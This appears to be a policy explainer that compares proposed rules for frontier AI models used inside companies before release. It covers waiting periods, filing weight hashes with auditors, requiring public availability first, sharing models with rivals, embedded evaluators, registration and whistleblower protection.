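Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much a waiting period for new AI systems would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is modest because research continues with the best system that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly weaker than the one still waiting.

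Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates rely on the same group's modelling, so their similarity only weakly confirms them. Lifland says the uncertainty is high and assumes, generously, that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but on these estimates the proposed wait would provide less time than that.

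The boundary between research and other work would also be hard to enforce. Amodei notes that AI companies have used models for years to filter training data and make chips run more efficiently. If staff used a new model to improve a general coding tool during the wait, researchers could use that tool to build the next model.

#### Filing a model's fingerprint

annawang avoids this problem by barring all internal use except safety testing. The wait would start when the developer sent an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights. Changing even one weight would change the hash, but nobody could reconstruct the model from it. The auditor could therefore check later whether the version in use was the one the developer had filed, without having held a copy.

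The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90, since more capable models may have problems that take longer to find. A developer that wrongly treated a model as exempt would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one version for a specific purpose, such as countering a harmful model with a repaired one.

Developers could keep training during the wait. annawang rejected a stricter design that would also block further training, partly because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing. Since a developer could file new versions continually, staff might always be using a version at least ten days old, without stopping work during the wait. The main weakness is that a hash can't reveal a version the developer never filed.

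#### Requiring public use first

Patel would let a company use a model to build its successor only after the model had been available to the public for 90 days. This reverses the usual incentive, because each month the company delays release also delays its work on the successor by a month.

The public version could have safeguards and refuse to help with frontier AI research. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable was also available to the public. The law would have to define a minimum level of public access, because a company might otherwise release a version so restricted or expensive that hardly anyone used it. Patel's rule would also increase the pressure to release a model before its safeguards were ready. If officials delayed a release, they would also delay the company's research, so decisions like those over Fable and GPT-5.6 would matter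 much more.

### Sharing models between companies

Another proposal is for a company to give rival laboratories access to each model as soon as it starts using the model internally. Rivals have the skill and the motive to find the model's faults. Sharing would also remove much of the advantage of keeping the model in-house, though the public might still have no access.

Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, discusses a far more radical version from the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a proposed agreement between the United States and China. Under the plan, everyone could see almost anything that any one AI researcher could see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. If participants disliked what someone was doing, they would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

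Trade secrets are an especially serious obstacle to sharing. An API would keep a model's weights and training code secret, but rivals could still distil the model. Sharing everything would make sense for a company only if its main competitors did the same. A company that wanted to comply in name only could set very low usage limits for rivals or withhold the tools that make the model effective.

### One model under each design

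The company in the earlier example trains its model from autumn to 15 January, lets staff use it from 1 February and sells it from 1 June. In the table, the company is assumed to keep to this plan except where a rule forces a delay.

| Design | What others learn, and when | When staff can use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Release trigger alone | The public gets a report by 1 June | 1 February |
| Quarterly reports that include much stronger unreleased models after 30 days of use | The public gets a report in April | 1 February |
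| Anthropic's June framework, with the last risk report on 1 January | The public gets a system card on 1 June and a risk report by 1 July | 1 February |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan | Officials get a quarterly filing in spring, or an earlier one if research automation changes materially; the public gets test results on 1 June | 1 February |
| Amodei's November principles | The company assesses risks in autumn and by 1 February, and embedded evaluators could examine the work | 1 February for ordinary work; between 16 March and 15 April for building a successor |
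| annawang's wait | An auditor gets a hash on 15 January | 1 February with a 10-day wait; 15 April with a 90-day wait |
| Patel's wait | The public can use the model from 1 June | 1 February for ordinary work; 30 August for building a successor |
| Sharing with rivals | Rivals can use the model from 1 February and the public from 1 June | 1 February |

Company-wide coverage has no row because its effect depends on the date or event that lawmakers attach to each duty.

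Small details can matter as much as the choice of trigger. If the quarterly rule required 60 days of internal use instead of 30, the company would reach 60 days on 2 April, just after the quarter ended. The model would then first appear in the July report, after it had gone on sale. Anthropic's 14-day wait would end on 29 January, before staff in the example had started using the model, so it would not delay internal use.

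The designs differ more if the company never sells the model. A release trigger would reveal nothing about the model, but the quarterly report would still describe it in April. Under Patel's rule, the company could never use the model to build a successor.

### Seeing inside a company

Most of these designs require someone outside the company to find out about events inside it. One option is **embedded evaluators**, outside experts who work at the company with roughly an employee's access. Amodei would make them compulsory and notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* reports that the company gave six METR staff this kind of access in October 2026. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

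An embedded evaluator with access to usage records could notice that a model supposedly under test was writing product code. However, a company that invites evaluators voluntarily can end the arrangement. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants permanent government examiners whose access would not depend on the company's consent, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. To keep examiners from becoming too close to the companies they examine, the group would also rotate them and restrict job moves between the two.

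**Registration** would tell those examiners which models to ask about. Unlike New York's register of companies, the register would list models in training or internal use. annawang's hashes would be a minimal version, because each filing would record that a model existed without describing it. A dishonest company could leave a model out, but that would be a clear breach, whereas defining "testing" broadly may not break the law.

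**Whistleblower protection** helps most when a company has left a model off the register or hidden it from evaluators. Anthropic's framework would protect employees and contractors who report concerns in good faith, and ban contracts that restrict such reports. That is broader than California's protection, which covers only certain safety staff. Under the advocacy group's plan, a whistleblower's report could lead to a special examination.

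Employees can report a breach only if they recognise it. An engineer can tell much more easily whether a model is on a register than whether a company uses it "extensively". Precise triggers would therefore make whistleblowers more useful, even if officials could not observe those triggers directly.

### Secrets, workload and staff

Companies can reasonably object that reports on unreleased models would reveal their plans and research methods. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes keeping most filings about AI research confidential and requiring public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight. This would protect commercial information better than full publication, though someone could still leak or steal the filings. Under this proposal, officials could also know about a powerful model months before the public did.

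The burden on researchers depends on what they have to measure. The quarterly filings the group proposes would rely on figures such as the share of computing power that goes to research that AI systems do on their own, and the proportion of the systems' work that humans check. Companies could draw much of this from existing records. They would have four business days to file an update after a material change in research automation. A company might treat a long series of small changes as immaterial, but those changes would still appear in the next quarterly filing. The plan would not penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, which would give companies less reason to hide bad news.

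Regulators may not be ready for any of these alternatives. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals for regulation, finds that most of the necessary measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessment bodies do not yet exist. Anthropic also concedes that there is no mature industry of independent evaluators.

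Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the government do the first examinations itself, with special powers to hire experts and pay them more. It expects that officials could develop the expertise but not keep up with the number of examinations, so accredited private firms could take on some of the work later. In October, the federal government was still working out its approach, and a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping its relationship with AI developers, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

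Some designs need far fewer officials than others. A small team could read quarterly reports from a handful of companies, but deciding whether a company may use a new model requires experts who can examine it within weeks. If the company has to wait for their decision, a shortage of experts will delay both its research and its releases. If it doesn't have to wait, its employees may have used the model for months before the experts decide. The advocacy group's plan would halt further development or deployment while a dispute over safeguards continued, so a slow regulator could delay a company for a long time.
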